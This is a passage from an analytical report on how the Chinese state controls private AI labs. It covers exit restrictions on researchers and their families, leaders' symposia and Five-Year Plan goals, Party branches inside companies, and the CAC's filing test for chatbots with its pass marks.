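The Journal's sources gave two reasons. Chinese officials feared that AI experts would reveal confidential information about the country's progress while abroad, and that a foreign government would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* cites a precedent for the second fear: Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the telecoms company Huawei, in 2018 at the request of the United States. The Decoder adds a worry that American companies would acquire valuable technology. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that with American companies offering salaries "in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars", China would naturally want to stop people leaving.

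These reasons would lead to different rules, so the rules give some idea of which reason matters most. Fear of arrest fits the 2025 warnings well, because they singled out America and its allies and were aimed largely at executives, who make better bargaining chips than engineers. It doesn't explain well why an engineer would need approval to visit a country friendly to China. Fear of leaks explains the reports that travellers had to file and the interest in what a person knows. But an executive's spouse or child seldom knows how to train a large model, so leaks are at most a small part of the reason for including families.

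The family rule is best explained as a way to keep people in China. A researcher at an approved conference abroad has a strong reason to return if their spouse and children can't leave the country. 吳 reports that the official aim was to stop core staff and close relatives from becoming a channel for leaks, and that outsiders speculate the real purpose was to prevent whole families from fleeing. The outsiders' explanation is only speculation, but it fits the design of the rule better than the official aim does.

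Bloomberg also linked officials' growing concern to Meta's purchase of Manus. During their review of the deal, the authorities reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. 黃 cautions that there is no evidence that the deal directly caused the restrictions on AI staff and their families. Officials had been discouraging travel for at least a year before the deal, which supports this caution.

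### Order No. 841

Most of the practice predates the published law. Premier Li Qiang signed a regulation on exit and entry that the government released on 31 July 2026 and that took effect on 15 September, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Most of its nineteen articles cover subjects such as travel warnings, foreigners' visas and the agencies that handle paperwork. The last sentence of Article 4 is the part that matters to AI labs.

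In the newsletter Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), that sentence covers a citizen who violates "export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. MOFCOM or another competent department of the State Council may then bar the person from leaving, and immigration officers enforce the decision at the border. Under Article 6, the deciding department must tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision and how to seek redress, but it may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

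Article 4 has two other grounds for a ban: fraud with travel documents and crimes abroad against national security. Both carry terms of six months to three years. The regulation sets no time limit on bans for violations involving technology, as Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation* for the law firm DLA Piper.

Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, read the technology ground narrowly. They say a ban requires an actual violation, and the authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. They also say the order creates no new general system of exit approval. If they are right, the order can't be the legal basis for the approvals Bloomberg describes, which depend on how much a person matters to the country and involve no accusation of wrongdoing.

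| | Exit ban under Article 4 (technology ground) | Approval system in Bloomberg's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | A violation that may endanger industrial or technological security | The strategic importance of the person's work |
| Starting point | The person may leave unless a department bans them | The person may not leave until an authority agrees |
| Who decides | MOFCOM or another central department | "Relevant authorities" |
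| Relatives | Only if they commit a violation themselves | Some spouses and children |
| Notice | In writing, with exceptions for security and criminal cases | Agencies inform the people affected; no published rule or list |

吳 takes the opposite view, that the order provided legal grounds for the tightening that followed. This is hard to reconcile with the order's text, but officials may not need the order. Song and Guan cite an older provision, Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, as the existing basis for exit restrictions. It allows central departments to stop people from leaving if they may endanger national security and interests, even if they haven't broken any law. The State Secrets Law also requires people in classified posts to get approval before they go abroad. If officials have classified some of the work at a private lab, requiring approval for the researchers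 who do it would be lawful and ordinary. Neither law obviously covers a spouse going on holiday, so the reported family rule looks more like informal guidance than an application of either law.

The Han Kun reading may also offer less protection in practice than it appears to. The sentence in Article 4 ends its list of rules with "other regulations" and requires only that the violation *may* endanger security. It doesn't require a court or regulator to have punished the person first, whereas the ground for document fraud applies only after administrative detention. A violation can also be easy to commit. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could count as sending controlled technology abroad, and they list AI researchers among the people who need particular care. Suppose a researcher explains a controlled training technique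 to a former classmate over dinner in Singapore. On a strict reading, the researcher has exported it, and once they return, MOFCOM could bar them from leaving China for as long as it chooses.

On the day the order took effect, Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that it gave China a wide remit, and that the outside world would learn how China applies it only "after there are cases of implementation". The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) carries the interview, along with the view of Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University that the rules send a message about leaks in sensitive fields. The two Newtalk articles, published two weeks later, discuss the order but name nobody barred under its technology ground. A first case could also go unnoticed, because even the person concerned may not learn the reasons if the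 department invokes national security under Article 6.

Song and Guan, writing about public officials, also distinguish an employer's custody of travel documents, which is an internal matter, from a formal exit restriction, which border officers enforce. By the same logic, DeepSeek's researchers were under no reported exit ban in March 2025. Their employer was holding their travel documents, and a researcher who resigned could at least have asked for them back. A government list of strategically important people is harder to escape, because a name could stay on it after the person changes jobs.

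Since 1 July 2026, outbound-investment rules have also restricted companies from sending technical staff across borders in connection with exports that China prohibits, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. A lab that wanted to move a team to Singapore would have to consider these rules even if each member was free to travel.

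### Effects on the movement of talent

There is little evidence on the effects of the travel restrictions, and most published commentary is prediction. The only reported case of a founder cancelling a trip on instructions dates from 2024. There don't seem to be good figures yet on whether researchers from the Chinese labs attend fewer foreign conferences or whether the labs find it harder to hire. Such figures would be hard to interpret because American visa rules also keep some of the same people away.

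The Next Web cites an 89% fall since 2017 in the migration of AI talent to the United States. Most of that period came before any of the reported curbs, so they can explain only a small part of the fall. If anything, officials seem to be restricting a move that was already becoming rarer, although those who still want to leave may include the people China most wants to keep.

Bloomberg predicted that engineers with global ambitions would have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. This seems plausible, since the approvals apply to people who have already become important. A graduate student can still leave, and now has a reason to do so before joining a frontier team. Walsh told Information Age that China had done a "very good job" of attracting AI talent home in recent years, "but it now seems these might be one way journeys". A researcher in California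 with an offer from Moonshot would have to weigh the risk of needing permission for every later visit to friends or former colleagues. Earlier departures and fewer returns would take years to show up in the data, and both would work against the government's aim of having the best researchers in China.

*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) excerpts an interview with Li, a scholar at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Li suggests that people at the top of the field may still have the contacts and money to work abroad, while students, mid-career engineers and new founders find it harder to move. That may be right about visas and money, but it fits poorly with the travel approvals, which apply mainly to the elite and not to most students.

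Li is more persuasive on what is lost: "What stops moving is the tacit layer." Tacit knowledge is what people learn by working together and rarely write down, such as which of ten promising ideas failed and why. The Decoder remarks on the contrast between DeepSeek's open-weight models and how closely its engineers are guarded. The two are compatible if officials want to protect knowledge of failed experiments, which a downloaded model doesn't include. But China loses too, because a researcher who stays at home doesn't hear about the failures at Google.

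### Which decisions the curbs reach

Of the seven decision areas, the curbs mainly affect staff. They limit where a lab's employees can travel, and therefore whether the lab can send its best engineers to a foreign office or promise recruits freedom to travel. By the test set out earlier, this is supervision of the lab, because the lab can still hire these people and choose their work. The curbs feel much harsher than "supervision" suggests to the people on the list, who can't refuse them and whose children can't either under the reported family rule.

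The curbs also affect a lab's access to capital and customers, though less directly. A founder who must ask permission to fly to Abu Dhabi to meet an investor has to tell an official about a possible deal before it is agreed, and a slow answer could cause the deal to fail. The debriefings that the Journal described would keep the authorities informed about a lab's foreign contacts.

There are no reports so far of officials using travel permits to get a research project started or stopped. They do have the leverage to try, because they can refuse a founder's family permission to go on holiday. The restrictions could also affect research indirectly. If officials put people on the list because their work is important, engineers who want to keep travelling have a reason to choose less important work, which the authorities presumably do not want.

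## What do leaders' meetings, state plans and Party branches ask of the labs?

Officials who can keep a researcher in China still have to tell the lab what, if anything, they want that researcher to work on. Founders and officials come into contact in four main ways:

- At a televised symposium, a top leader gives a speech to invited business people, a few of whom speak first. State media then publish an official summary, known as a readout.
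- At a consultation, the premier or a ministry asks experts and companies for comments on a draft policy. Most of the information passes from the companies to the state.
- In a *yuetan* (roughly, an arranged talk), a regulator summons a company, tells it what it has done wrong and requires a correction.
- Informal guidance may be a phone call or a private meeting, and its content can range from a hint to an order.

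The most visible of these contacts are also the least useful for giving orders. A leader who wanted DeepSeek to train a model for a ministry would more likely have someone phone Liang Wenfeng than ask him in front of dozens of other business people and a camera crew. More symposium footage therefore wouldn't settle whether the state directs the labs.

A yuetan, in which regulators summon a company's executives, is more forceful. The NDRC used one to get its cooking-oil price freeze, and regulators summoned Jack Ma and other Ant executives the day before they halted the company's share sale. The NDRC reportedly summoned the founders of Manus over their company's sale to Meta. A yuetan is normally supervision, because the regulator wants a fault corrected. It would become direction if the regulator demanded a new project as the correction.

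Private guidance is the hardest to study. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) gives one glimpse of it, in talks that included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. More often, outsiders see only the behaviour that guidance might have caused. In July 2026, for example, Chinese technology companies declined to meet a visiting delegation of advisers to the US Congress. The refusal alone doesn't show whether officials had privately asked for it. Observers took it as a sign of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy, according to Razdan's *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (2026). But any Chinese AI company also had its own reason to avoid the visitors, because the US was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models at the time.

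### The symposia of early 2025

At least three founders of the main labs have attended a symposium with Xi Jinping or Premier Li Qiang since January 2025.

| Date | Host and subject | Lab founder known to have attended | Host's reported remarks on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Li Qiang, draft Government Work Report | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | None |
| 17 February 2025 | Xi Jinping, the private sector | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | None |
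| 19 January 2026 | Li Qiang, draft work report and Five-Year Plan | Yan Junjie, MiniMax | None |
| 10 April 2026 | Li Qiang, the economy | Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | None directly; "intelligent transformation" of manufacturing |
| 13 July 2026 | Li Qiang, the economy | No names in the English readout | Large-scale commercial use of AI |

The meeting of 20 January 2025 was a consultation held as part of revising the Government Work Report, the annual programme that the premier presents to the legislature in March, as ChinaTalk's *China AI Policy Updates* explains. Liang spoke there about the AI industry, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025), on a Hangzhou government website. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so officials must have invited Liang before R1 made the company famous abroad. DeepSeek was already known in China, where its earlier V2 model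 had set off a price war.

The English readout, Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), mentions neither Liang nor AI. Li asked the guests to work hard in their fields, to "actively report on social conditions and public opinion", and to make more policy suggestions. These requests were general enough to apply to people outside AI, and the guests included people from health, education and sport.

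The readout does not record what Liang said, and he may have had little or no influence on the finished report. In it, Li promised to "support the extensive application of large-scale AI models", but the government had already launched its "AI Plus" initiative, a campaign to spread AI through the economy, in the previous year's report.

Xi's symposium four weeks later was much grander. Six business leaders spoke, from Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the agricultural company New Hope, Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and Xiaomi. Liang did not speak. He is known to have attended because CGTN (2025), the state broadcaster's international channel, pointed him out in footage of the audience. Fortune (2025) also relied on video and media reports for its list of other guests. Executives from ByteDance and Baidu did not attend, according to a Reuters report carried in Nukta's *China's Xi holds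 rare meet with business leaders amid US tech rivalry*.

The full readout, Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), does not mention AI in well over a thousand words. Much of it is promises to business. Xi said officials would open more markets, make loans easier to get, deal with unpaid bills and curb arbitrary fines, inspections and seizures. In return, companies were to focus on their core business, innovate, obey the law and give to charity.

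Two of Xi's demands relate more closely to control. Xi said it was imperative to "align thoughts and actions with the CPC Central Committee's assessment" of China's situation and with its economic plans. He also wanted companies to adopt a "modern corporate system with Chinese characteristics", which in official usage includes a role for the Party inside the firm. In neither demand did Xi assign companies any work, so a founder could comply with both by attending study sessions and quoting official phrases, and still train the model he had planned.

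### Founders and leaders in 2026

Yan Junjie of MiniMax was one of nine speakers at Li's symposium in January 2026. He was only the second AI company representative to attend the premier's symposium, after Liang, according to Zhang's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. MiniMax had just listed in Hong Kong and was worth about $15 billion. The other speakers included the chairman of the State Grid Corporation, the president of Peking University, a choreographer and a badminton champion.

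The state owns the electricity grid and appoints the university's president, but it did not found or run MiniMax. The three men attended the same meeting and did the same thing there, so their attendance doesn't show which of them takes orders from the state.

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI attended Premier Li Qiang's economic symposium in April. Trivium China's *Li Qiang invites Moonshot AI to econ symposium* (2026) singled out Yang as the guest who mattered and said that senior leaders had by then met nearly every major Chinese developer of foundation models. It dates the meeting to 11 April, a day later than the official readout does. In that readout, Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs meeting on economic situation* (2026), Li hoped that entrepreneurs would do well in their industries and contribute to innovation, employment and incomes. The July readout, Xinhua's *China's premier chairs symposium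 on economic situation involving experts, entrepreneurs* (2026), does mention AI, but its call for "large-scale commercial application of new technologies such as artificial intelligence" concerns customers and products more than research.

Ministries also hold meetings like these outside AI to learn how business is going. Ten days after Yang's visit, the head of the NDRC held a symposium with private companies in metals, electric cars, industrial parks, lithium and textiles, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026).

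Xi has also visited AI companies. On 29 April 2025 he went to the Shanghai Foundation Model Innovation Center, which houses more than 100 companies, and called on the city to take the lead in AI development and governance (Xinhua's *Xi inspects AI industry in Shanghai, calling for its development* (2025)). StepFun demonstrated its latest models in connection with the visit. Tech Edition (2025) reported that the head of SenseTime, an older AI company, said afterwards that Xi had given strong and clear guidance on how China should pursue AI innovation. It is unclear what that guidance was. A manager at the centre told China Daily (2026) that the visit had validated the pace and direction of the centre's development, which sounds more like approval of existing work than a change of course.

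The language was stronger in February 2026, when Xi toured a technology park in Beijing and spoke to company heads, whom the readout does not identify. Xinhua's *Xi stresses sci-tech self-reliance in building modern socialist country* (2026) reports that he urged officials and companies to "pool all quality resources to secure breakthroughs" and to work faster on the country's weaknesses. Pooling resources could mean that a ministry takes computing power or engineers from a private lab for a joint project, which would be directing the lab, or that it funds a project and invites bids.

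### From a leader's speech to a company's budget

Chinese plans reach companies in stages. The Party's leaders set a theme, the State Council turns it into goals, and ministries and provinces write their own versions and offer funding. Companies then decide whether to apply. A private lab that ignores a plan breaks no law, but it may lose a grant, a cheap lease or a government customer to a rival that follows it.

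AI went through these stages in 2025. On 25 April the Politburo, the Party's top body of about two dozen leaders, held a study session on AI. At such sessions an expert gives a lecture and Xi gives a speech. Outsiders see only summaries of the speech, as Rebecca Arcesati of the think tank MERICS points out in DigiChina's *Forum*. The goals in the session's official title were self-reliance, an emphasis on applications and "healthy and orderly" development. Xi wanted China to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, and to support AI through procurement, tax policy and access to public facilities. He also wanted companies to lead the system of joint research between industry and universities.

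The Politburo's economic meeting the same day called for faster progress on AI Plus, continued work on core technologies and a new "technology board" in the bond market, according to Xinhua. The board would give technology companies another way to borrow. It is a typical way to steer companies, since they can choose whether to use it.

The State Council's AI Plus opinions followed on 26 August. ("Opinions" here are instructions to government bodies.) They set out six areas for AI: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The use of new intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications is meant to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

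These targets are ambitious, but they measure adoption, and no lab could be held to them because no lab controls how many factories, hospitals and households use AI. The NDRC is responsible for coordinating the campaign, and local governments and ministries are responsible for carrying it out. If the country misses the 70% target, an official may have to explain why, but a lab such as Moonshot would have no reason to.

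The opinions are permissive on research. They promise support for "exploration of multiple technical paths", new basic model architectures, and more efficient methods of training and running models. A government that meant to impose one line of research would not write this way. The text is a better guide to where funding may become available than to what labs must study. At the State Council's own study session on AI in February 2026, Li similarly called for forward-looking strategies on new technologies and pathways, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026).

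### The Five-Year Plan

The Party's Central Committee outlined the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, in recommendations it adopted in October 2025. Li (2026) called the result an inspiring blueprint in *Report on the Work of the Government*, his March 2026 address to the legislature.

The recommendations call for China to implement AI Plus "comprehensively", to use AI to change how scientists do research, and to take the lead in industrial applications. They also call for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology and for a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data. They support companies in general taking on more national research tasks and leading consortia.

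Their most forceful passage promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI models aren't on that list. One plausible reason is that Party leaders think the private labs are doing well enough with models and see the chip supply as the weak point. If so, the labs' success has reduced the attention they get from planners but increased the security services' interest in them.

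None of the published passages described here sets a research task, target or deadline for a named private lab. Such tasks could still exist out of public view, since ministries keep parts of their research project lists secret and a lab that accepted a sensitive contract would have no reason to advertise it. The published plans are therefore good evidence that the state has no public system for assigning work to the labs, but much weaker evidence about private arrangements.

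The state has given AI tasks to named private companies before. In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology chose Baidu to lead a national platform for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. The ministry was mostly giving a national title to work the companies had already chosen, rather than directing them to new work. Baidu had launched its Apollo self-driving project that April, and Alibaba had been developing its "City Brain" in Hangzhou since 2016. The title probably helped the companies with local governments and customers.

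The state gives clearer instructions to companies it owns. In February 2026 Zhang Yuzhuo, head of the agency that oversees the central government's companies, chaired a meeting on the agency's own AI Plus programme. China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reported officials and experts saying that these companies should become key providers of computing infrastructure and promote AI across industries. State-owned companies sometimes ignore such instructions, as the 2010 property case shows, but Zhang at least had a defined group of companies to instruct, which did not include the private labs.

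### Xi's speech in Shanghai

In July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first he had attended in person. *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that he encouraged open-source development and insisted that AI must always remain under human control. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China noted that Xi also called for new laws, systems to monitor technical risks and emergency procedures. Schaefer expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what labs may publish.

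Labs could therefore take from the speech that they could keep publishing their models for now but should expect closer inspection. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the conference, described the officials' language as "policy guidance that companies will interpret and may benefit from aligning with". This is a good description of steering. Such guidance also leaves a lot to the company, since a founder who hears both "open source" and "controllable" has to guess which matters more.

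Moonshot launched Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference, and DigiChina's introduction calls the timing "seemingly coordinated". An official may have asked for it, but companies everywhere save big announcements for their industry's main trade fair, and releasing an open-weight model as Xi praised openness was excellent publicity. Officials influenced the launch at most, because a model this large takes so long to train that Moonshot must have decided what to build well before it picked the date.

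### Party branches

The Party has members inside most large companies, and its constitution requires a branch in any workplace with at least three full Party members. The Company Law obliges companies to provide the necessary conditions for the branch's activities, usually a room and some time. The Private Economy Promotion Law also gives the branch a role in political guidance.

The Party's constitution gives branches different jobs in state-owned and private companies. In a state-owned company, the Party organisation plays a leading role and discusses and decides major matters. In a private one, it carries out Party policy, guides and supervises the company in obeying the law, leads the trade union and youth league, and promotes the company's "healthy development". The constitution does not give it the power to decide major matters, though Party leaders could have used the same wording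 for private companies if they wanted branches to choose a lab's projects.

Much of a branch's ordinary work is study. A notice from Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) to its Party organisations listed twelve compulsory reading items for staff and students in May 2025, including the Politburo's AI session and Xi's remarks at a tree-planting event. A private lab's branch probably assigns less reading than a state university does, but this is one way an engineer might learn that leaders want "self-reliance" in AI, without anyone telling them what to do about it.

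There is little information about Party branches at the labs themselves. Alibaba has had a Party committee since 2008. ByteDance also has one, and its secretary, Zhang Fuping, was also the company's editor-in-chief. In April 2018, after regulators shut down ByteDance's popular joke app, founder Zhang Yiming publicly apologised and promised to strengthen Party work and expand the content-review staff from 6,000 to 10,000. The branch's role in this case concerned the content users saw, and the pressure came from the regulators.

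There seem to be no published accounts of a Party branch at DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax taking part in a research decision. All three very likely have branches, since a company full of graduates from China's best universities will almost always employ the three Party members needed to form one. Finding a branch at one of them would prove very little, because most non-state firms have Party cells, including many that make nothing of interest to the state.

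People disagree about whether branches influence business decisions. Those who think they do point out that a branch secretary is often a senior manager, who attends the meetings where the company makes its decisions, hears about plans early and has a duty to the Party. In 2017 German business groups in China complained that Party organisations were seeking a say in foreign-invested companies, and warned that some German firms might leave. So branches, or the officials above them, do sometimes want to influence how a company is run.

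A Party branch may give the Party little control over a private company, because the branch secretary also works for the founder. The secretary depends on the founder for salary and promotion, and the founder can overrule them on any business matter. A founder who picks a loyal colleague for the post also gains a useful contact in the local Party, which is close to the "capture" that Milhaupt and Zheng describe. The German complaints are weak evidence about the labs, because many foreign companies in China have a state-owned partner through which the Party can press its demands, while DeepSeek doesn't need one to do business.

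The sceptics seem right about normal times. A Party branch with no vote and no budget is poorly placed to choose between two model architectures. It could matter much more in a dispute, because officials who want to know what a founder is planning would have someone inside the lab to ask.

### What a seat at the table is worth

Attendance at a symposium is weak evidence of the government's priorities, though commentators often read a lot into it. RIETI concluded that Liang's presence in February 2025 "demonstrates" that the government had made AI a core part of its national strategy. But the chairman of New Hope, a company best known for animal feed, also attended, and he gave a speech. AI probably is a core part of the strategy, but there are better reasons to think so than Liang's attendance.

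A seat at a meeting with Xi may simply show favour. UTS's *What does Jack Ma's return to the spotlight mean?* quotes the China analyst Bill Bishop, who saw Ma's front-row seat and handshake with Xi as "clear signs he has been rehabilitated". Technology shares rose soon after the meeting. If a handshake can reassure investors, not getting one can worry them, so leaders can easily reward a founder with a sign of favour that the founder would then not want to lose.

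Leaders can also use invitations to co-opt people. After Xi's visit to Shanghai, an AI company posted a statement supporting technological self-reliance, according to Tech Edition. The statement required no sacrifice from the company, but it would make relying entirely on foreign chips slightly more embarrassing later.

The founder may instead be the one who wants the meeting. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that AI companies often describe access to city and provincial leaders as the most valuable thing local governments provide, ahead of office space and computing resources. Those leaders want jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, which their superiors assess them on. Liang also had something to ask for when he met Li in January 2025. The year before, he had told a Chinese interviewer that DeepSeek's problem was access to advanced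 chips, not money. It is not publicly known whether he raised this with Li.

The invitations also tended to follow success. Yan's came just after MiniMax's share sale, and Yang's came when Moonshot was already one of the country's best-known labs. This fits Naughton's observation that the state waits for winners and then takes an interest in them. If Trivium is right that leaders have met almost every major lab, a meeting is little evidence of whether a lab takes orders.

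Better evidence of direction would be a lab that published one plan, sent its founder to Beijing and then adopted another that made less commercial sense. No such case has been reported. DeepSeek released open-weight models before Liang met Xi and has continued to do so. Lab leaders also told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models. But they might not have told a foreign visitor if it had, and the reported talks on restricting overseas access suggest that at least some officials were considering doing so.

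### The pull towards applications

Among the seven decision areas, these channels probably have the most effect on customers and capital. AI Plus gives hospitals, factories and local governments a reason to buy AI products, which encourages labs to make what they want. A lab short of cash may move its engineers from long-term research to a factory-inspection system because a provincial government will pay for one. This kind of steering can change a lab's research aims even if no official has an opinion on them.

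Some labs can resist more easily than others. DeepSeek could rely on its parent's trading profits in early 2025, so the promise of government contracts gave it little incentive to comply. StepFun and Moonshot depended on outside investors, and MiniMax now has public shareholders who want revenue. Founders in that position can read the AI Plus target of 70% adoption by 2027 as a sign of future sales.

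The effect on labs' choice of chips and how they release models is smaller. Xi's call for self-reliance favours Chinese hardware and his praise of open source favours open-weight models, but neither requires a lab to do anything. Pressure over particular chips has come through other channels. Party branches can influence who gets a political post and what employees read, but there is no sign that they decide who leads a training run.

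## What must a model pass before the Chinese public may use it?

The CAC can keep a lab's chatbot off the public market in mainland China until the chatbot has passed filing. Filing therefore constrains labs more than leaders' speeches do, since a founder can applaud a speech without changing his plans. It is also the best-documented part of state control over the labs, because the government publishes the rules, the pass marks and a running count of the services that have passed.

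### Two filings and a registration

A public chatbot normally goes through two filings, while a simpler app may need only a local registration.

- Algorithm filing dates from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. They cover news feeds, short videos, search rankings and generated content, according to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion has to describe it to the regulator and assess its safety. Rules of January 2023 on synthetic media extended the duty to AI tools for text, speech and images, and to the companies that supply the technology behind them. Companies have ten working days after launch to file, so this step delays nobody.
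- Filing of generative AI services began under the Interim Measures of August 2023. The lab sends its test results to the cyberspace office of its home province or city, the national CAC makes the decision, and only then does the lab open the service to everyone.
- Registration is for apps that call a model somebody has already filed. A travel company that builds a trip planner on Qwen, for instance, registers with its local office and doesn't need to have the model tested again.

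The second step has a thin basis in law. Article 17 of the Interim Measures covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes any general chatbot. According to AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a translation in a database of AI laws, providers of such services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The article doesn't require them to wait for a response. An earlier draft did require them to apply to the CAC for an assessment before offering the service, as the Library of Congress (2023) notes. Regulators dropped that requirement but then ran the system much as if they had kept it. In Chinese law a filing (*beian*) is meant to be a notice rather than a licence, but in practice a lab can't launch without one.

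By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted filings for 1,245 services and local offices had registered another 955 apps, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. The CAC therefore accepted 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Foreign products must be filed too. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing that extends its Apple Intelligence features to tablets and laptops, according to a headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

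These totals show that many companies have passed the review, most of them nowhere near the frontier. They don't show how strict the review is, because they leave out companies that failed or gave up. Without that number, nobody outside the CAC can work out a pass rate.

It is also hard to say how long filing takes. Regulators have 30 working days to process an algorithm filing, but the Interim Measures set no deadline for the bigger filing. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024) quotes an employee of a Hangzhou AI company that failed its first attempt for reasons that weren't clear. The company asked its peers what to change, guessed, and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

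Labs now replace their models several times a year, so a wait of months for every new version would be a heavy burden. They don't seem to wait that long. DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash in October 2026, about five weeks after announcing it. The national testing standard helps to explain this, because it calls for labs to repeat their safety assessment in-house after an important update, but not to start again with the CAC.

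### Research that never reaches the public

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop and use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". A lab can train a model of any size and have its engineers write code with it for a year without filing anything under these rules.

The exemption for research is strong evidence that the Chinese government is not using filing to choose the labs' research. The US order on Anthropic in June 2026 went further than the filing rules in one respect, because it barred the company's foreign employees from using two models inside the company.

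The exemption helps labs somewhat less than it first appears to, because Article 7 applies to a provider's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A lab that hopes to serve the Chinese public one day can't easily remove a forbidden source from a finished model, so it has to choose its data with the test in mind from the start. A lab that builds a model only for its own researchers or for customers abroad doesn't have to choose its data with filing in mind, although other laws on personal data and state secrets still apply, and sending technology abroad can require a separate registration.

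The exemption in Article 2 is also easy to change. Seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures as departmental rules, so they could narrow the exemption without the legislature's approval.

### The test

The pass marks come from the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). It builds on TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024 translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, not compulsory. But according to its introduction, it supports filing, so a lab that wants to pass has little reason to ignore it.

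Both documents list 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to individuals such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

To prepare, a lab compiles a library of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each of the eight political and public-order risks, and updates it weekly. It also writes three banks of test questions and refreshes them monthly. The checks in the 2025 standard are as follows.

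| What the lab checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample of no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
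| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The 5% rule for data is strict because it applies to a whole source. If a lab samples 1,000 articles from a foreign newspaper's website and finds that 60 break Chinese content rules, it may not use any of the site, including the articles that comply.

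The requirement in the last row of the table probably has the most influence on how Chinese models talk about politics. Without it, a lab could pass most of the other checks on answers by training its model to refuse anything to do with China. The bank of questions the model should answer has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model may refuse only one in twenty. So a lab needs its model to answer questions on these subjects in ways that officials find acceptable.

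Chance has some effect on whether a service meets the 90% rule for answers. In a sample of 1,000, a service passes with up to 100 unacceptable answers. If the answers are independent of one another, a service whose true rate of unacceptable answers is 8% passes about 99% of the time, one at 10% passes slightly more than half the time, and one at 12% passes only about 3% of the time. The standard calls for two such samples, one checked by hand and one by software. If the two results were also independent, the service at 12% would pass both less than once in a thousand attempts.

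So the samples are large enough to separate a service slightly better than the passing threshold from one slightly worse. The test's weakness is that the lab writes the questions. The standard recommends using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and a lab that trains and tests on similar questions will score better than it should. The test method also does not forbid repeat attempts. With ten fresh samples of 1,000, the service that fails 12% of the time has about a one in four chance of passing at least once.

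Labs also helped write the test requirements. Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu helped draft the 2024 document, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the 2025 standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies help write technical standards in most countries, but the labs probably wouldn't have agreed to pass marks they couldn't meet.

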